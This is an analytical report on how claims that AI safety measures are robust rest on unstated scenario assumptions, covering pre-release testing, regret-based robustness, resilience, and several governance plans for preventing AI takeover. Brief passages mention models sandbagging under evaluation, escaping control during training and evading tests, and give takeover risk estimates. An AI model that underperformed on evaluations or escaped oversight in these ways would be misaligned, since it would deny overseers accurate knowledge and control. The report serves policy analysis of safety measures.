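# Hidden scenario assumptions behind AI safety measures said to be robust

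## What it means to call a safety measure robust

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Part of it deals with everyday faults such as biased or unreliable software. Another part deals with catastrophe: a pandemic engineered with an AI system's help, cyberattacks too large for any defender to handle, or AI systems that act against people's interests and that nobody manages to stop. Here, a measure is any technical, corporate or government action meant to lower the risk of catastrophe. Examples include training a system to refuse questions about nerve agents, a company's promise to guard its most capable systems against theft, and a government's limit on chip exports.

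People who recommend AI safety measures don't know how AI will develop. A scenario is one course that AI development, and the world's response to it, might take. In one scenario, AI spreads through the economy over decades, as electricity did. In another, AI systems take over the research that improves AI, and the technology changes beyond recognition within a year or two. Specialists disagree about which is closer to the truth, so a measure that looks worth taking in both is appealing, and its supporters call it robust. A robustness claim is the claim that a measure keeps much of its value across very different scenarios.

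Claims that a safety measure is robust are often wrong without anyone noticing, because the measure can depend on conditions that nobody wrote down. A scenario assumption is such a condition about the course of events, and it must hold for the measure to work.

### An example: testing before release

One safety measure is a rule that developers must test every new model (the trained system underneath a product such as a chatbot) for dangerous abilities before releasing it. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how this testing works. Evaluators first list the ways the model could cause harm, then design proxy tasks, which are safer stand-ins for the dangerous acts, such as breaking into a practice computer instead of a real one. They try to get the model to do these tasks. If it can, the developer holds back the release or stops training until it has dealt with the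 risk. If it can't, everyone concludes that the model is safe to release. For models that don't exist yet, evaluators look for precursor abilities, which are weaker skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones.

The conclusion "it failed the tests, so it is safe" carries the whole rule, and it holds only if a good many other things are true:

- Evaluators have thought of every route to harm that matters. Barnett and Thiergart consider this achievable, with effort, where the danger is human misuse. They doubt it where the danger is an AI system acting on its own, since it might find routes that have occurred to no one.
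- A model that fails the proxy task really can't do the dangerous task. If there is another path to the same harm, failure at the proxy says little.
- Evaluators can draw out what the model is able to do. In an early test on a common type of software flaw, the model GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of cases. As Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, recount, another team then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several.
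- The model does as well in the test as it would elsewhere. Experimenters have seen models do worse under evaluation than in other contexts, a pattern that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists under the name "sandbagging".
- The harm waits for the release. A thief may copy the model from the developer's servers, or the model may escape control during training or in-house use, and in either case the test comes too late.
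- The rule reaches whoever builds the dangerous model, including developers abroad.
- Testing keeps pace with the technology. If a dangerous ability arrives together with its precursor, or between one round of tests and the next, evaluators get no warning.
- Somebody acts on a bad result. Developers may have accurate findings in hand and let other priorities override them, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out.

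These are all facts about the world, not properties of the rule. If a parliament copied the law word for word from a country whose developers have secure servers, but its own developers didn't have them, the law would protect people in the first country but not in the second. A careful drafter could add a requirement for security audits or for tests before in-house use. But each addition makes the law depend on a different fact instead, such as whether the auditors are competent or whether a company reports honestly on what it runs internally.

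Several of the facts on the list are currently in doubt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that tests are not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful ability. It is also hard to predict real-world harm from test scores, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) attributes partly to fuzzy real-world goals and complex settings that are hard to reproduce in tests. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that more effort won't close this gap while evaluators judge models only by observed behaviour, because a test shows only the least a model can do. The Singapore document doesn't make this stronger claim. None of these sources dismisses testing as worthless. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task, evaluators know it has that ability. Barnett and Thiergart object to treating a clean result as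 proof of safety, but they would continue testing even where developers can't justify the assumptions behind the tests.

### Three senses of "robust"

Some people who call a measure robust mean that it works in every scenario. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a joint essay by two camps in the magazine Asterisk, comes close to saying this. One camp thinks AI will probably match top human experts at nearly everything within a decade and then go far beyond them, while the other expects change at the pace of earlier technologies. Both want independent auditors to evaluate AI systems during and after training, and they describe many such actions as "sensible in any possible future world".

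A single counterexample refutes that claim if it is taken literally, and counterexamples are easy to find. A testing rule, for example, does nothing if somebody trains the dangerous model in secret. The essay supports a narrower claim, that two camps who disagree about the long run agree on a list of policies now. That agreement is worth knowing about, but two camps represent only a small sample of possible futures.

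A more modest speaker means that the measure works in most scenarios. This sounds like simple counting until one tries to count. Scenarios have no natural units, and anyone who splits one bad scenario into ten variants can turn "works in most" into "fails in most". The difficulty is an old one in operations research. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, a philosophical study of robustness as a rule for decisions, go back to a formula that Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta proposed in 1972. It scores an initial decision by the share of acceptable outcomes that the decision leaves open:

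robustness of a decision = (acceptable outcomes still reachable after it) ÷ (all acceptable outcomes)

Its inventors acknowledged that this is equivalent to treating every outcome as equally likely and asking only whether each is acceptable. It therefore still relies on a judgement about probabilities, although people usually turn to robustness because they have no probabilities they trust. Mogensen and Thorstad think this worry may have an answer, but anyone who says a measure works in "most" scenarios should explain how they weighed them.

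The remaining sense is comparative. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the American research institute RAND on planning for the distant future, call a strategy robust if it does reasonably well against the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures. They measure this by regret, the distance between a strategy and the best one available in the same future:

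regret of a strategy in a future = (result of the best strategy there) − (result of this strategy there)

A robust strategy has small regret across many futures. The decision-maker chooses how small the regret must be; Mogensen and Thorstad could not find a numerical threshold in the RAND work.

A measure can work in every scenario and still have high regret, meaning that another measure would have brought much more benefit. Suppose, as an invented example, that making developers publish safety reports brings 1 unit of benefit in each of four scenarios, while licensing developers brings 8 units in three of them and nothing in the fourth. The reports work in every scenario, but their regret is 7 in three of them, while the regret of licensing is never more than 1. Someone who wanted a measure that never fails would choose the reports and give up most of the available benefit.

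Real applications tend to give conditional answers. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a 2000 study in which Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology, and the two together, over 1,611 combinations of assumptions about the economy and the climate. The combined policy was the better choice if severe damage from climate change was reasonably probable and so was an economy that departs from textbook assumptions about how people learn and how costs fall. Otherwise the case for it was weaker.

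From here on, this report uses "robust" in the comparative sense, so a robust measure must compare well with the alternatives, including doing nothing. It must also keep much of its own value when the scenario changes. This second requirement is needed because a useless measure has zero regret in a scenario where every option is useless, and it would be odd to count that in its favour.

### Load-bearing and vulnerable assumptions

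The vocabulary for analysing a plan's assumptions comes from military planning. Around 1990, RAND was helping the US Army think about its doctrine as much as thirty years ahead. The Soviet bloc was breaking up, so projecting current trends no longer seemed safe. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) proposed starting from the plan's own assumptions, defined as statements about the future on which an organisation's present operations or plans rest. The definition deliberately applies whether or not a statement is true, because planners so often mistake judgements for facts.

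An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a significant change in the plan. The 1993 report calls such an assumption "important", but Dewar switched to "load-bearing" in his 2002 book of the same title, *Assumption-Based Planning*. The newer term is better because the test has little to do with how much anyone cares about the assumption. The Army's planners assumed that it would fight alongside other nations' forces, and the Army had spent a great deal of money and energy preparing to do so. But if it had to fight alone on some occasion, its operations would stay the same, so the assumption was not load-bearing. The planners also assumed that American long-range weapons would be effective. That assumption was load-bearing, because the doctrine would be in serious trouble if it failed.

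An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could break it within the period that the plan covers. The period matters because any assumption can fail given enough time. The event needs to be only plausible, not likely. Dewar illustrates "load-bearing" and "vulnerable" with a dinner for two. The plan fails if the guest doesn't come, so the assumption that the guest is available is load-bearing. That assumption may be very vulnerable on a first date but is probably solid on a spouse's birthday.

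An assumption is dangerous when it is both load-bearing and vulnerable, and such assumptions are often unstated. Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions beneath the Army's draft doctrine, eight of which its developers had never stated. Their report prints nine of the 23 as examples, and the only arguably load-bearing ones among them were unstated.

The assumptions behind the testing rule can be sorted in the same way. The assumption that evaluators can draw out a model's abilities is load-bearing, because a clean result means little if they can't. It is also vulnerable, as the jump from 5% to 100% in the software test shows. Evaluators might also treat basic programming skill as a warning that a model may one day write complicated code with a hidden back door. The assumption that the basic skill appears first would then be load-bearing too, but it is hardly vulnerable, because Barnett and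 Thiergart give this order as an example of one that people can probably predict. Whether a round of tests takes two weeks or three is uncertain but makes little difference.

When a load-bearing assumption fails, a measure may collapse or reverse. Collapse means its benefit falls to about zero, as when a law doesn't reach the developer of the dangerous model. Reversal means it does net harm, as when a mistaken all-clear from a safety test leads a government to drop its other safeguards.

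### Six common assumptions and three views

Many AI safety measures, the testing rule among them, rest on some or all of six assumptions about how events will go:

1. Capabilities grow gradually, without large jumps, so that weaker dangerous systems precede stronger ones.
2. Danger gives legible warnings, signs that decision-makers recognise as such and can trace to their cause.
3. A few developers and chip suppliers remain points of control, through which a measure can reach most of the relevant AI activity.
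4. Institutions work, in that regulators are able to enforce the rules and governments want them to.
5. People can understand a problem and respond to it before the harm is beyond repair.
6. Those who hold the controls use them for everyone's safety and not for their own advantage.

Whether any safety measure can avoid relying on assumptions about future scenarios is disputed. Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors argue that some measures are robust, in that people can identify actions worth taking now without first settling their disagreements about the future.

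Others hold that a plan should name the scenario it suits or the event that triggers it. A company might promise to stop training if a model passes a stated threshold. This view conflicts with the first less than it seems to, because Lempert and colleagues found that robust strategies are often adaptive, meaning that they change as new information comes in. A plan for revising a measure may therefore succeed where a fixed measure would fail.

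The third view, called defence in depth, is that safety comes from combining measures so that if one fails, another still works. Asterisk's joint essay also lends this view some support. Its authors all say that nobody should rely on alignment, the training of AI systems to act in line with human values and intentions, as the last or only line of defence, and all want controls that work even if alignment fails. But they disagree about very capable systems. The camp that expects rapid change thinks the other controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. If so, a single development would defeat several layers at once.

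## The case that some measures are worth taking in every plausible future

The joint essay on actions that make sense whatever happens came out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where members of two camps looked for near-term questions that strongly divided them and were surprised to find none. One camp is the team behind *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and go far beyond human ability within about a year. The other is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists whose essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published the same month by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity. Nicholas Carlini, who brought the group together, wrote a first draft of the joint essay, and the others rewrote it until they all accepted it as their view.

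### What the two camps recommend together

Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues agree on six policies:

- Fund research on alignment, including ways to read a model's internal workings and to monitor its written reasoning.
- Keep current AI systems from controlling anything critical on their own. The examples are data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decisions.
- Require developers to disclose their safety measures and to explain why they believe a system is safe. Independent auditors should check them, and the law should protect whistleblowers and outside researchers.
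- Build enough technical expertise in government to follow the industry, evaluate models that bear on national security, and organise defences that AI companies can't put in place themselves.
- Let AI spread through the economy. People benefit from it and learn how it fails, and defenders can use it against threats such as cyberattacks. The two camps add that they don't mean forcing AI into everything as fast as possible.
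- Watch for a secret intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability that might follow once AI systems automate AI research. News of capability trends and safety incidents should reach the public quickly.

The two camps support some of these measures for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment is helpful but that other controls can manage the risk. The AI 2027 team thinks alignment is extremely important once AI becomes very capable, and the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that control without alignment is enough. The AI 2027 team also expects an intelligence explosion, while Narayanan and Kapoor think obstacles such as a lack of real-world data could hold one back, but both camps would want to know if one had begun.

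The rule about critical systems may be temporary. In a footnote, the AI 2027 team allows that people might later hand important decisions to AI systems, once somebody has rigorously shown that those systems are aligned or adequately controlled.

### Agreement, cost and later choices

The agreement is impressive because the camps share little else. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say the two views explain technology's effects on society so differently that people who try to mix them risk contradicting themselves. They add that if their own view is wrong, it is more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. A policy that both camps want has therefore passed a demanding test. The AI 2027 team would have little reason to ask for independent audits if audits were useful only in a world where AI spreads slowly, and Narayanan and Kapoor would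 have little reason to if audits were useful only when superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) was close.

The test also keeps two policies that other people call sensible off the joint list. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that limiting who can have powerful AI might help to contain a superintelligence, but they expect it to worsen more ordinary risks by concentrating the market. They think releasing models for anyone to download would help society cope with ordinary AI but might let a superintelligence escape control.

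Most of the listed measures impose a small burden compared with a catastrophe or a halt to AI development. A whistleblower law or a team of government engineers takes nothing away from most people who use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also give a moral reason to prefer such measures, arguing that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who doubts that AI is dangerous can accept a disclosure rule more easily than a ban.

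The same measures can help a government make better choices later. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself, for example by funding research on how criminals and terrorists actually use AI. A government that knows this can tighten or relax its rules as events unfold. They also argue that if the two sides can't achieve even the "easy" policies, there is little hope for radical ones. Someone who wants an international halt to AI development therefore has a reason to start with auditors and technical staff, because a halt would need inspectors too.

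Holden Karnofsky, who writes about catastrophic risk from AI, made an earlier version of this case in 2023. When people asked him what the plan was for avoiding a catastrophe from misaligned AI, he said he thought in terms of a playbook, a collection of moves that each help a little if they go fairly well and a lot if they go very well, even when people neglect the others. He contrasted this with starting a company, which takes a plan because doing nothing guarantees failure and several things have to go right. His moves were alignment research, standards with monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and security against the theft of models. He thought even imperfect security might force a thief to spend months on each attempt, which could be enough time to matter.

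Karnofsky didn't think all of these moves were safe. He thought supporting an AI company had the greatest downside, since such a company could do almost unlimited harm and outsiders have no sure way to judge its leaders. (He disclosed that his wife was president of the AI company Anthropic.) A playbook suited his own view that the world has a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the effort devoted to preventing one hardly grows. He recognised that people who think the default odds of avoiding a takeover are close to zero want something more like a plan.

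### Resilience instead of restricted access

Narayanan and Kapoor's larger proposal is resilience, a society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep functioning. They contrast it with nonproliferation, by which they mean limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI. Nonproliferation measures include export controls on chips, licences for developers, and a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

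Resilience measures, which defend the places where harm would happen, need fewer assumptions than a rule about testing models before release, because they can work even if the attacker's model was stolen, came from abroad, or passed a poor test. Someone who wants to release an engineered virus needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Companies that make DNA to order can screen what customers ask for, and governments can track dangerous materials, without knowing which AI model helped the attacker, or whether one did. Against cyberattacks, hospitals and power companies can use AI to find the weaknesses in their own systems before an attacker does.

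Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation is brittle. The knowledge needed to train a capable model is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so governments would have to enforce the limits ever more harshly, and one leaked model or cheaper training method could still undo them. They also object that such limits concentrate power. They update the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). There they estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. If restrictions can delay access by only months, they argue, the urgent task is to prepare for the day when everyone has the capability.

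Even on their own account, though, not all of resilience is robust. They sort resilience policies into four groups and call only three of them "no regret":

- broad support for democratic foundations such as a free press
- groundwork, such as research funding and technical expertise in government
- direct protections, such as early warning systems and the reporting of incidents

The fourth group includes open model releases and competition among developers. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that these might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend these measures cautiously and advise being more ready to change course.

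"No regret" is also a weaker label than it sounds. Narayanan and Kapoor ask only that a policy stay "helpful, or at least not harmful" if its main assumptions turn out to be wrong, which is not the same as low regret in the RAND sense. A free press passes this test easily, but that doesn't mean a government worried about engineered pandemics should spend its next million on journalism instead of DNA screening.

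Resilience also requires more from government than restriction does. A president can restrict AI companies by decree, but resilience requires legislators to fund it, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of schools, hospitals and utilities to act on warnings. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US federal government isn't known for competence at this kind of work. As of May 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, which both camps support. The proposal therefore depends heavily on working institutions, even though it avoids relying on a few points of control.

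### The forecasts that both camps shared

One weakness of the argument from agreement is that the camps disagreed mainly about the long run. They thought much alike about the next few years, as they acknowledge in the joint essay. Five of its eleven points are about how AI will develop. Both camps considered AI a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, their term for systems that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They thought this would probably not happen before 2029. They expected the world in early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025, with AI systems still unable to discover new science independently. They also thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028.

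These forecasts may explain much of the agreement about policy. People who expect several years of fairly ordinary progress will tend to favour measures that take several years to pay off, whatever they believe about the decades after that. If so, their agreement is weak evidence that the measures are worth taking in a future without those years of ordinary progress.

The forecast about tests is coming true early. One test that the camps thought AI might master was ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments that people can solve. When it came out in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that a new OpenAI model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard supporting software and 99.9% with software that used features designed by OpenAI. Scores rose similarly on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set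 of very hard mathematics problems that the joint essay doesn't mention. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, put the best score at about 5% in July 2025 and 97.6% in September 2026, on a corrected set of problems. Neither result refutes Narayanan and Kapoor, who had said in advance that high test scores wouldn't mean AI could do the jobs the tests imitate.

The forecast about new science is more doubtful. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, many of them with proofs that a computer can check, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors, and success in mathematics may not carry over to sciences that need experiments. Even so, the manuscripts make it hard to be confident that AI won't be discovering new science on its own in early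 2029.

The AI 2027 team has since abandoned the shared timetable. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo still judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They later raised that figure to about 75%. In November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although human researchers remained in control of the work.

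Within days, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually every task would arrive before 2028. A year earlier, in the joint essay, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI had been 2030 and Lifland's 2035. They acknowledge that they made the new forecast hastily, warn of possible modelling errors, and relied on METR's report more than on any other source.

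Narayanan and Kapoor have not followed them. On the same day, 10 November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reported in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI agents had attempted open-ended AI research and expert reviewers had unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended ones. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expects AI's large effects to take decades.

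The camps no longer share a forecast, and it remains open which is right about 2027. Wider agreement would not have protected them from error either. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with the best records in geopolitical forecasting), AI experts and the general public had all expected too little.

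If the fast forecast is right, some of the six policies remain much more useful than others. Watching for secret progress becomes more valuable. METR's investigation, for example, revealed that unreleased models were behind the speed-up at Anthropic. The investigation also exposed a risk of disclosure that the joint essay doesn't discuss, and any audit of the transparency policy would have to count it. Anthropic removed a good deal from the published report, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up might give others a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

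Government expertise would still help, but governments would have only a year or so to build it. The policy of letting AI spread through the economy looks the least robust. It makes sense if people can learn from small failures as they go. But both camps expect AI systems to stay misaligned, often in ways that tests miss. If such systems soon became superhuman, wide adoption would have given them access to much more of the economy.

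### Is partial value enough?

Supporters of the list can accept all this and still argue that a measure doesn't have to work everywhere to be worth taking. Karnofsky, for example, expected companies to find ways around safety standards, but still thought that weak, voluntary standards would push companies to take more care.

The reply is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a measure costs *c*, brings a benefit *b* in the futures where it works, and brings nothing in the others. If *p* is the chance that it works, the measure is worth taking when

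*p* × *b* > *c*, or *p* > *c* ÷ *b*

A hypothetical reporting rule that costs 1 unit and brings 20 when it works needs only a 5% chance of working to break even. People such as Narayanan and Kapoor, who think that nobody has well-founded probabilities for AI risk, could therefore judge the rule worthwhile without a precise estimate, as long as they were confident that the chance isn't tiny.

The calculation changes sharply if the measure can do harm. Suppose that when the reporting rule doesn't work, it does *h* units of damage by reassuring people falsely. It is then worth taking only when

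*p* > (*c* + *h*) ÷ (*b* + *h*)

If *h* is 10, the chance of working has to exceed 11 ÷ 30, or about 37%. The reply therefore holds for measures that at worst don't help, such as hiring engineers who turn out to have little to do. Low cost alone doesn't show that a measure is worth taking if it might mislead people or speed up a race.

Whether a measure is worth taking also depends on the political effort it requires. If a legislature will pass only one serious AI law in the next two years, a law with some value in every future may displace one with far more value in the future that actually occurs. In their November posts, the two camps set different priorities for that effort. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote that resilience must become central, while Lifland and colleagues called it "incredibly urgent" to pause frontier AI development or slow it substantially.

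## The case for tying plans to scenarios and triggers

Very strong security against the theft of AI models would do harm in at least one scenario, though guarding models seems good in any future and Karnofsky counted security among the moves that help even when people neglect the others. In that scenario, the United States and China both hold back from building superintelligence because each could sabotage the other's attempt. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that this standoff requires security good enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for the two governments to watch and disrupt each other's projects. If one side made its projects impenetrable, the other could no longer hold it back.

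Resilience raises the same difficulty. In the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. They want to make AI companies and the systems around them more resilient, which they hope would deter conflict. But the threat of sabotage can slow AI down only if those companies stay vulnerable.

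Robust measures may still be possible despite such cases, since a measure can compare well across many scenarios and still fail in one. But the cases give planners a reason to ask which scenario they are preparing for. Some planners respond by writing a separate plan for each scenario. Others make if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated action when a stated trigger is met.

### Plans ordered by political will

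Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorts scenarios by how much effort governments and companies are willing to make. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sets out five plans for dealing with AI systems whose goals conflict with people's interests. When political will is lower, people have less lead time to spend on safety before they have to move on to more dangerous systems.

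| Plan | Who is willing to act | What they have to work with |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years, with slow and controlled growth in AI capabilities |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years for concentrated safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | Its lead over its rivals, 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside the company | A limited share of the company's computing power |
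| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing, so the priority is to build political will |

The plans call for different work. A research programme that needs five years to produce results would suit Plan A, but under Plan C the company would use up its lead before the first results arrived. The company would then have to hand the remaining safety work to AI systems quickly, perhaps in a makeshift way. The team in Plan D would try to get as much safety research as possible from AI systems and prepare for a handover that is at least plausibly safe.

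Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Even so, he recommends putting most effort into Plans C and D, because he also considers how likely each situation is. A simplified version of the reasoning is

value of preparing for a scenario = (chance of the scenario) × (fall in risk that preparation brings there)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that preparation would cut the risk by 5 percentage points in a scenario with a 10% chance, and by 2 points in a scenario with a 50% chance. Preparing for the first would cut the overall risk by half a point and preparing for the second would cut it by a whole point, so the second deserves the effort even though it is the worse scenario to be in.

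This method's weakness is that it relies on the probabilities that robust planning was meant to do without. Someone who thinks an international agreement is fairly likely could accept all of Greenblatt's risk estimates and still put the effort into Plan A.

### Four scenarios and an off switch

Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the two papers on the limits of testing, and his colleague Aaron Scher sort scenarios by how governments respond to AI. They rate each scenario for four dangers: people losing control of AI, misuse by terrorists and others, war between great powers, and "lock-in", meaning a bad situation that becomes permanent, such as a worldwide dictatorship.

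| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-Touch | Private companies lead and governments intervene little | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| US National Project | The US government races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Threat of Sabotage | Countries slow each other down by threatening to sabotage AI projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
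| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the ability to stop dangerous AI work, and later use it | Low | Low | Low | Mid |

Barnett and Scher expect the Light-Touch scenario, which is close to the present situation, to be temporary, because governments will step in once AI matters enough to their armies and economies. They also doubt that heavy investment in defensive technology could make this scenario safe, because some weapons, especially biological ones, look much easier to make than to defend against. That approach is close to the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, so if Barnett and Scher are right, resilience is less robust than its supporters think.

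For the National Project to work, the United States must keep a substantial lead, prevent theft, avoid war with rivals who feel threatened, and keep control of AI systems that are rapidly improving themselves. It must then turn its technical lead into stable control over everyone else without becoming a tyranny. Barnett and Scher think the project is too dangerous to pursue, though they suggest ways to make it a little safer in case a government goes ahead anyway.

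Barnett and Scher themselves favour a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI work, for decades if necessary, until researchers understand how to make such systems safe. Governments don't currently want a halt, so Barnett and Scher first ask for the ability to carry one out, which they call an Off Switch. It would consist of laws, institutions and technical means for monitoring specialised chips and shutting down dangerous projects.

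Barnett and Scher expect people who reject their view of the risk to want this ability too. A government could use the same monitoring against terrorists, and having the ability doesn't oblige anyone to use it. A halt could also follow from any of the other three scenarios, for example if a National Project's leaders realised they were losing control. This argument for the Off Switch is close to a robustness claim. They divide the future into scenarios and then pick a first step partly because it would be useful in all of them.

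Their ratings make the Off Switch look safer than an attempt to build one might be. The ratings are based on the general description of each scenario, so the low figures describe a halt that works. The table has no row for a halt that some countries join and others secretly evade. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among the drawbacks of the Off Switch. They also admit that an authoritarian government might abuse the power to stop AI projects, though they think careful design and shared enforcement could reduce that risk. According to *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, the Off Switch depends on fewer conditions than the other options, but agreement between rival powers may be harder to get than several easier conditions combined.

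### The AI Futures Project's Plan A

The most detailed plan of this kind is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It describes a scenario, called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Without such a delay, its authors expect superintelligence around 2030. Unlike *AI 2027*, which was a prediction, Plan A is a recommendation.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, explains how it works in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

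1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down the existing ones (they could find 98.5%, on the authors' estimate).
2. They move the chips to data centres that both countries can inspect, so that neither has to trust the other.
3. They allow AI capabilities to rise, but only up to a shared ceiling that they lift together.
4. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as able as the best human experts. These systems work on alignment inside guarded data centres, where other AI systems and human staff watch what they do.
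5. Around 2040, once people are very confident that AI systems are aligned, they give them the final say over certain powers, such as the use of nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows.

Alexander gives three reasons against a slower schedule. Such a deal might not last, since the START treaties on nuclear arms held for a few decades and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran for barely two years. A government that had hidden 1.5% of its chips could use them to build a dangerous system in somewhat more than a decade. And as chips and algorithms improve, developers will need less hardware to train such a system, until inspectors can no longer find everyone who could do it. So the authors chose the length of the plan partly by estimating how long its main assumptions would hold. This is unusually careful by the standard of the military planners who invented the term "vulnerable assumption",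 because the authors expect the assumptions to fail and aim to finish the plan before they do.

Replying to a critic online, one of Plan A's authors put the chance that the deal would dissolve or degrade significantly by 2040 at about 50%, and the chance of a secret project building expert-level AI undetected by then at about 10%. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if the plan does happen.

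With odds like these, the consequences of a broken deal matter a lot. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares the plan to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with wooden buildings. Under the deal, the two countries hold back AI software but keep building chips. If the deal then failed, an intelligence explosion could run on far more hardware and might go ten times faster. The AI Futures team's answer includes giving each side the means to destroy the other's chips, which should discourage both from breaking the deal. That might deter a deliberate breach, but it is less reassuring if the deal decays slowly and neither side can tell when it has ended.

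The choice between Plan A and a complete shutdown, which the team calls Plan S, also depends largely on how long an agreement could last. If it could last fifty years, a shutdown would give researchers far more time. The team chose Plan A because it expects any agreement to weaken, but acknowledges that Plan S might be better.

Another criticism concerns the plan's form. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped improve Plan A while the team was writing it, calls its approach "selective optimism". The American government makes only good decisions because the story requires it, while everyone else is supposed to behave realistically. Ngo objects that readers can't easily tell which events they should try to bring about and which are there to make the story believable. This is a serious fault for anyone looking for hidden assumptions, because the plan depends on a competent and well-meaning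 American government, which is simply stipulated in the story.

In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures team concedes it would have liked to separate forecast from recommendation more clearly, and says it published a list of the plan's assumptions partly for this reason. It thinks the scenario format inherently blurs the two, but prefers it to policy papers whose writers never commit to any picture of the future. Krier, an AI policy specialist, had also objected that such a detailed plan stacks disputed assumptions on one another and leaves too little room for trial and error. The team replies that Plan A would give people about ten extra years to experiment, with the results open to the public. It also quotes Eisenhower's remark that plans are worthless but planning is everything, and says that writing the scenario showed it which of its favourite ideas were incompatible.

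The reply about experimenting holds only once the United States and China have made the deal, which the team itself considers unlikely. The reply about planning is stronger, because some of the work would still be useful if the plan failed. Alexander thinks engineers could have the equipment for monitoring data centres ready in one to two years, and Barnett and Scher's Off Switch would need similar equipment.

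### Knowing which scenario one is in

A set of plans is useful only if people can choose the right one. The condition can be written down. Suppose a specialised plan brings a benefit *b* in the scenario it was made for and *w* in any other, while a general plan brings *g* everywhere. If *q* is the chance of identifying the scenario correctly, the specialised plan is better when

*q* > (*g* − *w*) ÷ (*b* − *w*)

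With invented values of 10 for *b*, 4 for *g* and 0 for *w*, planners need to be right 40% of the time. If the specialised plan instead does 5 units of harm in the wrong scenario, that rises to 60%.

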